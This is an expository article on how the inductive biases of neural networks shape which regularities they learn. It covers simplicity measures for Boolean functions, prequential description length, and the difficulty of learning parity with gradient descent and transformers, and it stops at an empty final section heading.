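# Do the learning biases of neural networks decide which regularities they acquire?

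## Why the data alone do not decide what a network learns

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over another when both fit the training data. Every neural network needs one. A network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, it learns from a finite set of examples, and any finite set of examples fits many rules. Tom Mitchell formalised the notion in 1980, as *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025) recounts, as any basis for choosing between generalisations apart from consistency with the training examples. The bias can come from the network's design, from the procedure that adjusts its numbers, from the order or format of the examples, or from earlier training. Researchers disagree about how far such biases decide which regularities a network acquires. (A regularity is a pattern in data that lets a learner predict one part from another,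 such as a rule, a correlation or a law.)

A very small case shows the problem whole. There are two inputs, each 0 or 1, and two labelled examples: (0,0) has the label 0, and (1,1) has the label 1. Sixteen rules assign a 0 or a 1 to the four possible inputs. The two examples rule out twelve and leave these four:

| Rule | (0,0) | (1,1) | (0,1) | (1,0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the first input | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
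| Copy the second input | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| AND (1 only if both inputs are 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OR (1 if at least one input is 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two examples fit all four rules, and a million more copies of them would not help tell the rules apart. To find out which rule a learner has acquired, one has to test it on (0,1) and (1,0), because each rule gives a different pair of answers.

### The parts of a learner

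A network's architecture is its fixed layout, which consists of its units, their connections and the arithmetic each unit performs. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) describes the architecture as fixing a class of functions, one for each setting of the weights, and learning as the search for a good setting. The loss is a number that measures how badly the network's outputs match the labels. Gradient descent calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. When many settings bring the loss equally low, the search determines which of them the network ends up with.

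A network with a single unit can express all four rules if the unit computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b and answers 1 when the sum is positive and 0 when it is negative. In both training examples the two inputs are equal, so each step of plain gradient descent changes w₁ and w₂ by the same amount, and the difference between them stays the same throughout training. The sums for (1,0) and (0,1), the two inputs missing from training, differ by that same amount. A unit that starts with equal weights therefore gives both the same answer, so it can learn AND or OR but cannot learn to copy one of the inputs. Starting weights are usually random, so the rule the unit learns depends partly on chance, and training on the two examples does not remove that dependence.

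Developers usually check a trained network on held-out examples, which come from the same source as the training data but are not used in training. In the small case, these would be more copies of (0,0) and (1,1), and all four rules would pass. The check would not test generalisation beyond the training distribution, which is performance on inputs from a different source or in a different mix, here (0,1) and (1,0). D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found the same problem in production-grade systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records. They varied arbitrary choices such as the random seed, a number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples. Networks with equally good held-out scores then behaved differently on stress tests, which use specially designed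 inputs.

Large models usually go through two phases of training. The first, pretraining, is long and uses broad data. In this phase, a language model repeatedly assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or piece of a word), and its loss, −Σ log p(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁), grows as the probability of the actual token shrinks. The second phase, fine-tuning, is shorter and trains the same weights on a narrower set of data. A network therefore starts fine-tuning with weights that pretraining has already shaped. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, a 2025 paper, argues that pretrained networks can have an entirely different set of inductive biases from networks trained from scratch.

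### No free lunch, and the reply

Suppose that the true rule is equally likely to be any of the four. A learner that answers 0 at (0,1) is right if the rule is AND or "copy the first input", and a learner that answers 1 is right in the other two cases. The same holds at (1,0), so every learner averages 50 per cent on the unseen inputs. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) generalize this count in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. With n possible inputs, k labels and m examples, kⁿ⁻ᵐ rules fit the examples, and equal numbers of them predict each label on any unseen input. David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved such results, known as no-free-lunch theorems, in the 1990s. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, reply that real data do not come uniformly from all possible rules. Under the uniform assumption, someone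 who had seen one million 1s in a row would have to consider 0 and 1 equally likely to come next. They also used trained networks to compress the labels of image and tabular datasets well below the length that random labels would need.

The reply refutes the idea that learning is hopeless, but a learner still needs a bias. Ebtekar and colleagues give the example of a function on the numbers 0 to 18 with three known values, f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. Most people would guess f(x) = x, which gives f(0) = 0. The function x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11), taken modulo 19, fits the three values just as well and gives f(0) = 9. Past success cannot supply a bias to a learner that starts with none. When Ebtekar and colleagues apply the counting argument to a series of learning problems, they find that solving the earlier ones leaves every possible rule for the next equally open, unless the learner already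 favoured some series over others.

Sterkenburg and colleagues make a different point about the explanation that networks generalise because real data are simple and networks prefer simple rules. They argue that the simplicity of real data is a substantive assumption, and that its content depends on the measure of simplicity. The explanation also leaves open which of the four rules a network will learn, because the fact that most real data have structure does not determine whether a given network will learn AND or OR.

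### Holding the data fixed and changing the learner

An experiment, unlike counting, can reveal which bias a particular network has. The experimenter keeps the training data fixed, changes the learner, and checks whether the new learner acquires a different regularity. The training data must fit at least two rules, and the test must include inputs on which those rules disagree.

McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, ran this test on English questions. To turn "the dog does bark" into a question, a speaker moves "does" to the front. The rule could be to move the first auxiliary verb in the sentence or to move the auxiliary that belongs to the main verb. These rules give different questions for a sentence such as "the cats that don't swim do run". The main-verb rule gives "do the cats that don't swim run?", and the first-auxiliary rule gives "don't the cats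 that swim do run?". McCoy and colleagues left all such questions out of the training set, although the networks did practise copying the corresponding statements unchanged. After training, they checked the first word of the questions the networks produced.

Recurrent networks read a sentence word by word and keep a running summary of it. The GRU and the LSTM are two such designs that engineers often treat as interchangeable. In a comparison of several recurrent networks, the GRU put the main verb's auxiliary first in 78 per cent of cases and the LSTM in 5 per cent, both medians over 100 runs. Both used the same form of attention, a mechanism through which the output stage can look back at the input. The comparison is imperfect because the GRU fit the task less well, getting 77 per cent of ordinary test sentences entirely right, against 98 per cent for the LSTM.

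A narrower change in the same study is better evidence. An LSTM's internal memory can hold values of any size, whereas a GRU keeps its values between −1 and 1. When McCoy and colleagues bounded the LSTM's memory in the same way, its share of main-verb answers rose from 5 to 43 per cent, while its accuracy on ordinary sentences stayed at 98 per cent. With the same training data, this one change to the network's arithmetic moved it much closer to the other rule.

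A single training run can mislead, because among networks of one older recurrent design that differed only in random seed, the share of main-verb answers ranged from 17 to 90 per cent. Comparing architectures is also difficult, since two designs rarely differ in only one respect. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) uses a single architecture because controlled comparison is "delicate".

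Changing the loss while keeping the same training sentences can also change which rule a network learns. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, trained transformers, the architecture behind current language models, from scratch on five tasks, each ambiguous between a rule based on grammatical structure and a rule based on word order. In one example, a statement, a marker and the matching question form a sequence of 21 tokens. Ordinary language modelling computes the loss on all 21 tokens, while a variant computes it on only the ten tokens of the question. Of the five training objectives they tried, only ordinary language modelling consistently led to the rule based on grammatical structure. This comparison does not quite separate the learner from the data, because ordinary language modelling also trains the network to predict the statements,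 which the variant leaves out of the loss.

Some experiments change the learner but do not identify the rules it acquires. In *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained more than 6,000 small language models and varied the activation function, the fixed curve that a unit applies to its input. They tuned the curves on one dataset, froze them and trained new models with them, so that only 128 numbers carried over. Curves tuned on a dataset improved training on that dataset in all seven cases, and curves tuned on mathematics did worse than the standard ones on natural language. The choice of activation function therefore affects how efficiently a model learns. But Teney and colleagues measured only loss and accuracy, and two models can reach different losses while relying on the same rules.

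### Selection, order and reach

An inductive bias can select among rules that fit the data equally well, set the order in which a network learns them, or make a rule impractical to learn. Demonstrating each effect requires different evidence.

The four-rule case isolates selection among the available rules, which matters most in networks large enough to express almost anything. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels of an image dataset with random ones, and standard networks still fitted the training set almost perfectly. Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude that a limit on the functions such networks can express does not explain why the same networks generalise well from the true labels. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) takes a similar view of language learning, holding that in large networks soft preferences among the available rules matter more than the limits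 on which rules are available.

The order in which a network learns rules affects which rule it follows when training stops. Shikhar Murty and colleagues found in 2023 that transformers trained on the ambiguous question task began to follow the main-verb rule only long after they had reached perfect accuracy on the training examples. Researchers who stopped training at perfect accuracy would have reported a different bias. Ahuja and colleagues pruned attention heads (the components that carry information between positions in a sentence) and found that subnetworks for both rules coexisted throughout training, even while the behavior of the whole network was closer to one of them.

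A network cannot learn a rule that no setting of its weights can express. The single unit described above cannot express "exactly one input is 1", so no amount of data would teach it that rule. In larger networks the limit is more often practical, in that some setting of the weights would express the rule but gradient descent does not find it with the available data and computation. A practical limit is harder to establish, since a failure may only mean that training was too short or badly tuned.

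### The frequency explanation

On a rival account, models learn what is frequent in their data, and the learner's design matters little. If the strict form of this account is right, changing the learner while keeping the data fixed should not change which regularity is acquired, but changing how often a pattern occurs should. The bounded LSTM counts against the strict form, at least for data that are consistent with two rules.

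Ordinary text seldom fits several rules equally well. If (0,1) with the label 0 and (1,0) with the label 1 are added to the training set that four rules fit, "copy the first input" becomes the only rule that fits, for any learner able to express it. A large body of text usually contains such deciding examples, but they may be rare, and experiments are needed to find how rare they can become before the learner's bias decides which rule it learns.

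Work on vision gives the data-first view some support. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) finds that no single inductive bias explains which internal features recur across many separately built networks. Among four models that differed only in their training data, the one trained only on faces scored 0.056 on the study's measure of universality, compared with 0.102 to 0.106 for the models trained on varied objects. However, shared features are different from learned rules, and an effect of the data may not be due to frequency.

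Teney and colleagues come closer to separating the two. They tuned activation functions on text whose tokens they had scrambled, which preserves how often each token occurs but destroys the order. The resulting functions worked very poorly, so the match between learner and data in their experiments depends on more than token counts. But scrambling also destroys the frequencies of phrases and longer patterns, so the result does not rule out an explanation based on those frequencies.

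## What counts as a simple regularity

Researchers often say that neural networks have a simplicity bias, meaning that they tend to learn the rules that fit the data and score low on some measure of complexity. Researchers use many such measures, and the same rule can score very low on one and very high on another.

Three functions that each take three bits and return one are enough to show the disagreement. The dictator function copies the first bit. Majority returns the value that appears at least twice. Parity returns 1 if the number of ones is odd. A function's truth table is the string of its outputs for the inputs 000, 001, 010 and so on up to 111. The dictator's truth table is 00001111, majority's is 00010111 and parity's is 01101001.

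### Short programs and short formulas

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. In symbols, K(x) = min{|p| : U(p) = x}, where U is a fixed general-purpose programming language and |p| is the length of the program p. Switching to another language changes K by at most a constant, because a program can begin with an interpreter for the old language. The constant hardly matters for long strings, but it outweighs the differences in K between eight-bit strings, so K cannot usefully rank the three functions. No algorithm can compute K for every string, either.

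Lempel-Ziv complexity is a computable stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, from the family of compression methods behind ZIP files. The 1976 version reads a string from left to right and cuts it into words, ending each word as soon as it differs from every earlier stretch of the string, so repetitive strings have few words. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) uses the formula log₂(L) · [N(x) + N(x reversed)] / 2, where L is the length of the string and N counts its words. A string of identical bits scores log₂(L). The digits of π have high Lempel-Ziv complexity even though a short program can print them. A function's score also depends on the order in which its truth table lists the inputs, which is not a property of the function.

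Another measure is the length of the shortest logical formula of a fixed type. A formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF) is an OR of terms, each of which is an AND of input bits or their negations. Wesonga (2026), in *Formalizing PARITY Circuit Lower Bounds in Lean*, defines the size of a DNF as its number of terms. A function's complexity is then the number of terms in its smallest DNF. The majority of three bits, for example, is (x₁ AND x₂) OR (x₁ AND x₃) OR (x₂ AND x₃), which has three terms.

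### Sensitivity, degree and frequency

The sensitivity of a function f at an n-bit input x is the number of bits whose flipping changes f(x), and its average sensitivity is the mean of this number over all 2ⁿ inputs. Flipping any bit changes parity, so the average sensitivity of parity on three bits is 3. For majority on three bits, no single flip changes the output at 000 or 111, but two of the three possible flips change it at each of the other six inputs, so the average sensitivity is 12/8 = 1.5.

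Fourier degree comes from writing the function as a polynomial. If +1 stands for the bit 0 and −1 for the bit 1, every function on n bits has exactly one expansion f(x) = Σ c(S) · ∏ xᵢ, where the sum runs over all sets S of input positions and each product runs over the positions in S. The degree is the size of the largest set with a non-zero coefficient. Parity on three bits is the single product x₁x₂x₃, so it has degree 3. Three-bit majority also has degree 3, since O'Donnell (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, gives its expansion as ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

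Average sensitivity and degree both depend on the sizes of the sets with nonzero coefficients. The squared coefficients of a function with outputs ±1 add up to 1, and the average sensitivity equals Σ |S| · c(S)², the average set size weighted by those squares. For majority, three quarters of the weight is on single bits and one quarter is on the triple, so the average sensitivity is ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 3 = 1.5. The degree is the size of the largest set with any nonzero weight, however small. It also depends on the arithmetic used. In arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0, parity is x₁ + x₂ + x₃, and O'Donnell notes that its degree is then 1.

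For continuous inputs, frequency takes the place of set size. A function on the interval from 0 to 1 can be written as a sum of waves, f(x) = Σ c(k) · e^(2πikx), where wave k completes |k| full cycles across the interval. A function is simple in this sense if most of its weight is on waves with small |k|, so that its output changes slowly. Rescaling the input changes the frequencies, so comparisons need a fixed scale. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) notes that earlier studies used the sensitivity of a network's output as a proxy for complexity, and proposes a measure based on the relative size of the function's highest-order derivative.

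### Order of statistics, and rank

A rule that sorts inputs into two classes may rely on simple or complex statistics of the input variables. First-order statistics are the means E[xᵢ], second-order statistics are the covariances E[xᵢxⱼ] − E[xᵢ]E[xⱼ], and higher moments are averages of products of three or more variables. For the majority of three bits, each bit is 1 three quarters of the time in one class and one quarter of the time in the other. Assigning every input to the class with the nearer mean reproduces majority exactly, even though majority has Fourier degree 3.

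In three-bit parity, the two classes have the same means and covariances. The inputs labelled 1 are 001, 010, 100 and 111, and those labelled 0 are 000, 011, 101 and 110. In both classes, each bit is 1 half the time, and any two bits are both 1 a quarter of the time. The lowest-order statistic that differs is the average of x₁x₂x₃, which is ¼ for label 1 and 0 for label 0.

Rank applies to linear maps, y = Wx. It is the smallest r for which the matrix W is the product of a matrix with r columns and a matrix with r rows. A map from 1,000 inputs to 1,000 outputs has a million entries, but if its rank is 1, 2,000 numbers determine it. Those numbers may be random, so a map of low rank can still require a long program. Conversely, the map that copies each input to the matching output has the full rank of 1,000 but needs only a very short program.

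### Three functions compared

| Measure | Dictator | Majority | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average sensitivity | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Fourier degree | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Terms in the smallest DNF | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Lowest order of statistics that separates the classes | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The dictator is simplest or joint simplest in every row, but majority's rank varies. It ties with parity on degree, ties with the dictator on the order of statistics, and falls between them on the other two measures. Some measures do not separate the three functions. Entropy, which depends only on the proportion of ones in the truth table, is at its maximum for all three because each table has four ones. Valle Pérez and colleagues also use a measure that adds the fraction of single flips that change the output to the fraction of double flips that do. On three bits the sums are ⅓ + ⅔ for the dictator, ½ + ½ for majority and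 1 + 0 for parity, so all three functions score 1.

The disagreements grow with the number of bits. A program for parity counts the ones and checks whether the total is odd, so its length stays the same however many bits it reads. (A program that prints the whole truth table must also state n, which takes about log₂ n bits.) The smallest DNF, however, has 2ⁿ⁻¹ terms, or 1,048,576 for 21 bits. If a term left out a bit, it would stay true when that bit flipped, but the parity would change, so the formula would be wrong on one of the two inputs. Each term must therefore mention all n bits, so it covers only one input, and parity equals 1 on 2ⁿ⁻¹ inputs. *CNF Encodings of Parity* (Emdin, Kulikov and colleagues, 2022) gives this proof for the mirror-image formula, an AND of ORs.

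Parity is simple by Lempel-Ziv complexity as well as by program length. Each extra input bit doubles the length of parity's truth table, and the new half is the old table with its two halves swapped, so 0110 becomes 0110 1001. The extra bit adds only about two words to the Lempel-Ziv count because both pieces have occurred before.

How complex majority is also depends on the measure. On 21 bits, its smallest DNF has 352,716 terms, about a third as many as parity's, but its average sensitivity is only 3.7, compared with 21 for parity. The dictator scores 1 on both measures, so majority is nearly as complex as parity by DNF size but much closer to the dictator by average sensitivity.

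Parity needs an exponentially long formula because the form of the formula is restricted. According to *Simplifier* (2025), a circuit can compute parity on n bits with n − 1 gates if it may use any two-input gate, including "exactly one input is 1", and with 3(n − 1) gates if it may use only OR and negation. Emdin and colleagues note that helper variables, which store intermediate results, cut the mirror-image formula from 2ⁿ⁻¹ clauses to at most 4n. The number of layers also matters. Wesonga gives a machine-checked proof of the known theorem that circuits with a fixed number of layers d ≥ 2 need size exponential in n^(1/(d−1)) to compute parity. A claim about short formulas must therefore specify which gates and how many layers the formulas may have.

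### Description length and prequential coding

Description length depends on the data as well as the rule, unlike the measures so far. It adds the bits needed to state a rule to the bits needed to correct its errors. If a model with weights θ gives the label y the probability p(y | x, θ), the total is L(θ) − Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ), where L(θ) is the number of bits needed to state the weights. The second term comes from coding theory, which shows that a good code uses about −log₂ p bits for an outcome of probability p. A label predicted with probability ½ takes 1 bit, and one predicted with probability 0.99 takes about 0.015 bits.

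Which of two rules gives the shorter description can depend on the amount of data. Suppose each label is the majority bit of a random three-bit input. Copying the first bit gives the right label for six of the eight possible inputs, and correcting its errors takes about 0.81 bits per example. If the majority rule takes 20 more bits to state (an arbitrary figure), copying the first bit gives the shorter description for up to 24 examples, and the majority rule does from 25 onwards.

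For a neural network, L(θ), the number of bits needed to describe the weights, can be very large. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, measured the number of bits needed to encode the labels of MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. Without a model, each label takes log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, for a total of 199,000 bits. Writing out the weights of an accurate network at 32 bits each would take more than 8.6 million bits, so using the network would seem to make the description far longer.

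Prequential coding avoids writing out the weights. Imagine a sender who has the images and the labels, and a receiver who has only the images. They agree in advance on an architecture, starting weights and a training procedure. The sender transmits the first few labels with a plain code, and both parties train identical networks on them. The sender then uses the network's predictions to encode the next batch of labels, both parties retrain on everything sent so far, and the cycle repeats. The total is

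L = Σ −log₂ pᵢ₋₁(yᵢ | xᵢ),

where pᵢ₋₁ is the network trained on the first i − 1 examples. (In practice, researchers retrain only at intervals.) The sum adds up the learner's prediction errors as data arrive, so a learner that predicts well after few examples gets a low total. Blier and Ollivier reached 4,100 bits on MNIST in this way. A variational code, which transmits the weights at limited precision, took 22,200 bits. Both figures are upper bounds on the shortest possible description of the same labels, and they differ by a factor of five.

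The prequential total includes both the rule and the remaining errors. To estimate the rule's share, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, subtract the number of bits needed to encode the labels with the final network. On a plot of the bits needed for each successive label, this difference is the area between the learning curve and its final level. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, point out that interpreting the difference as the rule's share needs a proof, because every transmitted bit encodes a label, not a weight. They show that, for networks that fit their training labels almost perfectly, the expected difference is an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights under a code derived from the training procedure.

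A small example shows how much the result depends on the learner. Suppose the sender transmits the truth table of three-bit parity in order, from 000 to 111. A learner that treats every input as a separate case learns nothing about the next label from the earlier ones, so each of the eight labels takes 1 bit. A second learner starts with eight equally likely rules, each the parity of some subset of the three bits. All eight rules give 0 for the input 000, so the first label takes no bits. The labels of 001, 010 and 100 take 1 bit each and together determine all the others, so the total is 3 bits. The dictator function, which is the parity of the subset containing only the first bit, also takes 3 bits, so the two functions at opposite ends of the table are equally simple for this learner.

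A prequential length thus depends on both the dataset and the learner. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) calls it the information content of a dataset "relative to a learning algorithm". *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) adds the Kolmogorov complexity of the learner to this length, which gives an upper bound on the Kolmogorov complexity of the data. The added term includes any answers that the designer built into the learner, but no general method can calculate it exactly.

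### The circularity objection

If simplicity is defined by speed of learning, the claim that networks prefer simple rules can become circular. A rule counts as simple because networks learn it easily, and its simplicity is then used to explain why they learn it easily. Prequential estimates are open to this objection when the learner used to measure simplicity is also the one whose behaviour needs explaining. Marty and colleagues describe a simple model as one that a learner can acquire from few examples. Measures that do not mention learning can also make the claim circular if a researcher chooses the measure after seeing what a network learned, since there are so many measures that one will usually make the result count as simple.

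Fixing the measure of simplicity in advance avoids circularity, because its predictions can then turn out to be wrong. Valle Pérez and colleagues trained networks on functions of seven bits whose truth tables had equal numbers of zeros and ones, and so the same entropy. If entropy were the right measure, the networks should have generalised about equally well on all of them. But their errors varied considerably, and tended to be larger for functions with higher Lempel-Ziv complexity. Lempel-Ziv complexity did not predict every result either, because networks did well on some functions that had the maximum score. Valle Pérez and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks' bias follows a stronger notion of complexity. That inference keeps the simplicity bias and changes the measure after the result, so it avoids circularity only if someone specifies the stronger measure and tests it on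 new functions.

A measure that depends on the learner can also yield a prediction that could prove false, if the measurement and the test use different data. Marty and colleagues estimated the description length of each feature in separate training runs, then predicted how much mixed data a network would need before it switched from one feature to another. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The correlation could have been low, so the test was not circular. But the method uses one fact about how networks learn to predict another, and does not explain why some features take fewer examples to learn.

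Other measures involve networks but not training. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) takes the smallest weight norm, a standard measure of the total size of the weights, among all networks of a certain type that print a given string. For strings of high Kolmogorov complexity K, this minimum grows in proportion to K / log₂ K. Any long string with a short program can therefore be printed by a network with small weights, but gradient descent may not find that network.

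Networks trained by gradient descent on random examples have great difficulty learning parity when it involves many bits, even though a short program computes it for any number of bits. Program length alone would therefore have wrongly predicted that parity is easy to learn. Average sensitivity would have predicted the difficulty, because it is as high for parity as it can be for any function.

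## What counts as a learnable regularity

The learnability of a regularity is how much data and computation a given training procedure needs to acquire it. A regularity can be hard to learn even if it takes few bits to state and some setting of the network's weights would express it. Parity over a subset of the input bits is a clear example. Suppose each input consists of 40 random bits and the label is the parity of four of them, but the learner does not know which four. There are 40 × 39 × 38 × 37 / 24 = 91,390 ways to choose the four, so naming the right set takes log₂ 91,390 ≈ 16.5 bits.

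The correct parity rule can be identified from very little data. Any two different parities disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so each random example rules out about half of the remaining wrong candidates. After 24 examples, the expected number of wrong candidates left is 91,389 / 2²⁴, or about 0.005. A program that checked all 91,390 candidates against those examples would almost certainly find the rule.

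Networks can express parities too. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained a network on the parity of a random subset of its d input bits. The network had one hidden layer of 10d units, which is wide enough to compute the parity of any such subset. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as d grew, and at around 30 bits the network did no better than guessing.

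### Why the gradient hardly depends on the target

The failure comes from the information that gradient descent uses. Let h(x) be the correct label, written as +1 or −1, and p(x) the network's output. With the loss ½(p(x) − h(x))², averaged over inputs, the slope of the loss with respect to one weight is

E[(p(x) − h(x)) · g(x)] = E[p(x)g(x)] − E[h(x)g(x)],

where g(x) is the rate at which the output changes with that weight. The term E[p(x)g(x)] is the same whatever the target is. Everything the slope reveals about the target is therefore in E[h(x)g(x)], the correlation between the target and g.

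Different parities are uncorrelated. With bits written as ±1, the parity of bits 1 and 2 is x₁x₂ and the parity of bits 1 and 3 is x₁x₃. Their product is x₂x₃, which averages zero over random inputs. Uncorrelated functions behave like perpendicular directions, so a single g cannot correlate strongly with many of them. The squares of its correlations with all the candidates add up to at most E[g²], so with N candidates the average squared correlation is at most E[g²]/N.

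Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove the corresponding bound for the whole gradient. Across N possible targets, the gradient's variance is at most G²/N, where G² limits the mean squared size of the output's derivatives. For the 2³⁰ parities on 30 bits, the bound is less than a billionth of G². For parities of four bits among 40, it is G²/91,390, so the gradients for two different targets typically differ by something like G/300. Training estimates the gradient from a batch of examples, and a batch of 500 leaves a random error of roughly G/22, which is much larger than that difference. The bound holds for any architecture, but it applies to a single point in training, and a slight push towards the right bits may still build up over thousands of steps.

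Michael Kearns's theory of statistical queries, from the 1990s, covers the whole of training. A statistical-query algorithm can request only approximate averages over the examples, such as how often the first bit is 1, and not the examples themselves. Gradient descent with slightly inaccurate gradients is an algorithm of this kind. To find a parity of k bits among n, such an algorithm needs a number of steps that grows as n raised to a power proportional to k.

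*Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that nearly identical average gradients do not prove that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) must fail on parity, because SGD computes each step from one or a few examples. With the right algorithm, one can reconstruct the target from the gradients on a list of random inputs. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) conjectures that gradient descent could learn a random parity in polynomial time from carefully designed starting weights. The difficulty of learning parity is thus well established for ordinary networks with ordinary random starting weights, but not for every network that gradient descent could train.

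The variance bound also concerns a set of candidate targets, not a single target known in advance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note, for example, that a suitable LSTM (a recurrent network whose gates control what enters and stays in its memory) can solve parity over all the bits.

Intermediate labels can supply the missing signal. In another experiment, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave a network several small images at once, each containing a line that sloped up or down, and trained it to output the parity of the slopes. Training with only the final label slowed sharply as the number of images grew, until it made no progress. Networks that also received a label for each image learned much faster, with 2,500 training steps compared with 20,000.

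### Staircases and leaps

Some target functions contain such intermediate steps. *The merged-staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2022) compares x₁x₂x₃ with x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. Both depend on the same three unknown bits out of d and have Fourier degree 3. A linear method, which fits weights to a fixed list of features, needs at least on the order of d³ examples to learn either. A wide two-layer network trained by SGD can learn the sum from a number of examples proportional to d, but that number is not enough to learn x₁x₂x₃ alone.

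The gradient shows why. Take a hidden unit that computes σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …), where σ is its activation function and σ′ is the slope of σ. The pull on each weight is proportional to the correlation between the target and xᵢσ′. Since xᵢ² = 1, the terms of the sum act on the weights as follows:

- The term x₁ pulls on w₁ with strength E[σ′], which is large from the start.
- The term x₁x₂ pulls on w₂ with strength E[x₁σ′]. This is close to zero until w₁ has grown, because σ′ hardly depends on x₁ before then.
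- The term x₁x₂x₃ pulls on w₃ with strength E[x₁x₂σ′], which becomes large once w₁ and w₂ have both grown.

The network learns the bits one at a time. When the target is x₁x₂x₃ alone, however, the gradient signal for w₁ is E[x₂x₃σ′], which is large only when w₂ and w₃ are already large. The same holds for the other two weights, so the only initial signal comes from the weights' small random starting values.

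The terms of a Fourier expansion have the merged-staircase property if they can be ordered so that each adds at most one new variable. Abbe and colleagues prove that this property is necessary for learning from on the order of d examples in their setting. It is also sufficient except for a vanishingly small set of functions, some of which have symmetries that stall training.

Leap complexity extends the idea to larger jumps. In Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, the leap of a function is

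Leap(h) = min over orderings of max over i of |Sᵢ \ (S₁ ∪ … ∪ Sᵢ₋₁)|,

where the sets S₁, S₂, … list the variables in each term with a nonzero coefficient. It is the largest number of new variables that any term adds, under the best ordering of the terms. The sum x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has leap 1 and the product x₁x₂x₃ has leap 3. The function x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇ has leap 4, because its last term adds four variables. Majority on three bits has the same degree as parity but only leap 1, since its expansion contains each bit on its own.

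Abbe and colleagues conjecture that SGD needs about d^max(L−1, 1) steps, each on a fresh example, to learn a function of leap L on d inputs. Every step updates d numbers per unit, so the total time is about d^max(L, 2), up to logarithmic factors. With 100 inputs and constants ignored, the staircase would take 100 steps and x₁x₂x₃ would take 10,000. Four bits among 40 would take 40³ = 64,000 fresh examples, whereas an exhaustive search needs about 24. Abbe and colleagues proved the conjecture only for a class of functions of normally distributed inputs, learned by two-layer networks trained one layer at a time, and they assumed that the number of relevant variables stays fixed as d grows.

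An experiment on 100 random bits supports the wider claim. The target had four terms, with 1, 5, 9 and 14 variables, each containing all the variables of the previous one. The test error plateaued while the network was finding the variables for each new term, then dropped when it acquired the term. The plateaus lasted roughly d steps for the first term, d³ for each of the two terms that added four variables, and d⁴ for the one that added five.

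### Why sensitive functions are hard for transformers

Researchers worked out leap complexity for fully connected networks, in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. Different functions are easy for other architectures. A recurrent network can compute the parity of a whole string by storing one bit and flipping it whenever it reads a 1. A transformer has no running state, and its attention mechanism takes weighted averages over positions. Without additional mechanisms, flipping one of n input bits changes the transformer's output at any other position by only about 1/n.

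That limit would rule out parity on long strings, but it would also rule out copying the first bit, which transformers learn easily. Real transformers also use layer normalisation, which rescales the activations at each position to a standard size and can magnify small differences. David Chiang and Peter Cholak showed in 2022 that this allows a transformer to express parity, but found that training did not reach that solution.

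Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explain the gap between expressing and learning by the cost of that magnification. For a transformer with H attention heads that computes a function f on n bits, they prove that

C · E[magnification²] ≥ (average sensitivity of f) / √(n log n) − H/n,

where C grows with the size of the weights. The average sensitivity of parity is n, so the right-hand side grows roughly as √n, and either the weights or the magnification must grow as strings get longer. For majority, whose average sensitivity grows only as √n, and for copying the first bit, the bound does not grow with n.

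A network that magnifies small differences between inputs also magnifies small changes in its weights. Hahn and Rofin prove that if a sufficiently wide transformer computes parity on long strings, an arbitrarily small random change to its weights changes the output by a mean squared amount of at least about 1 (a squared change of 1 would take an output from ±1 to 0). Any solution for parity is therefore an isolated point in the space of weights, surrounded by settings that compute functions much less sensitive to their inputs. In Hahn and Rofin's experiments, the loss around the trained solution became steeper with string length for parity but not for majority. The theorem makes failure likely but does not prove that gradient descent must fail, because it describes the solutions and not the search for them. The effect disappears if the transformer can write intermediate results on a scratchpad.

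### Comparing architectures on Boolean functions

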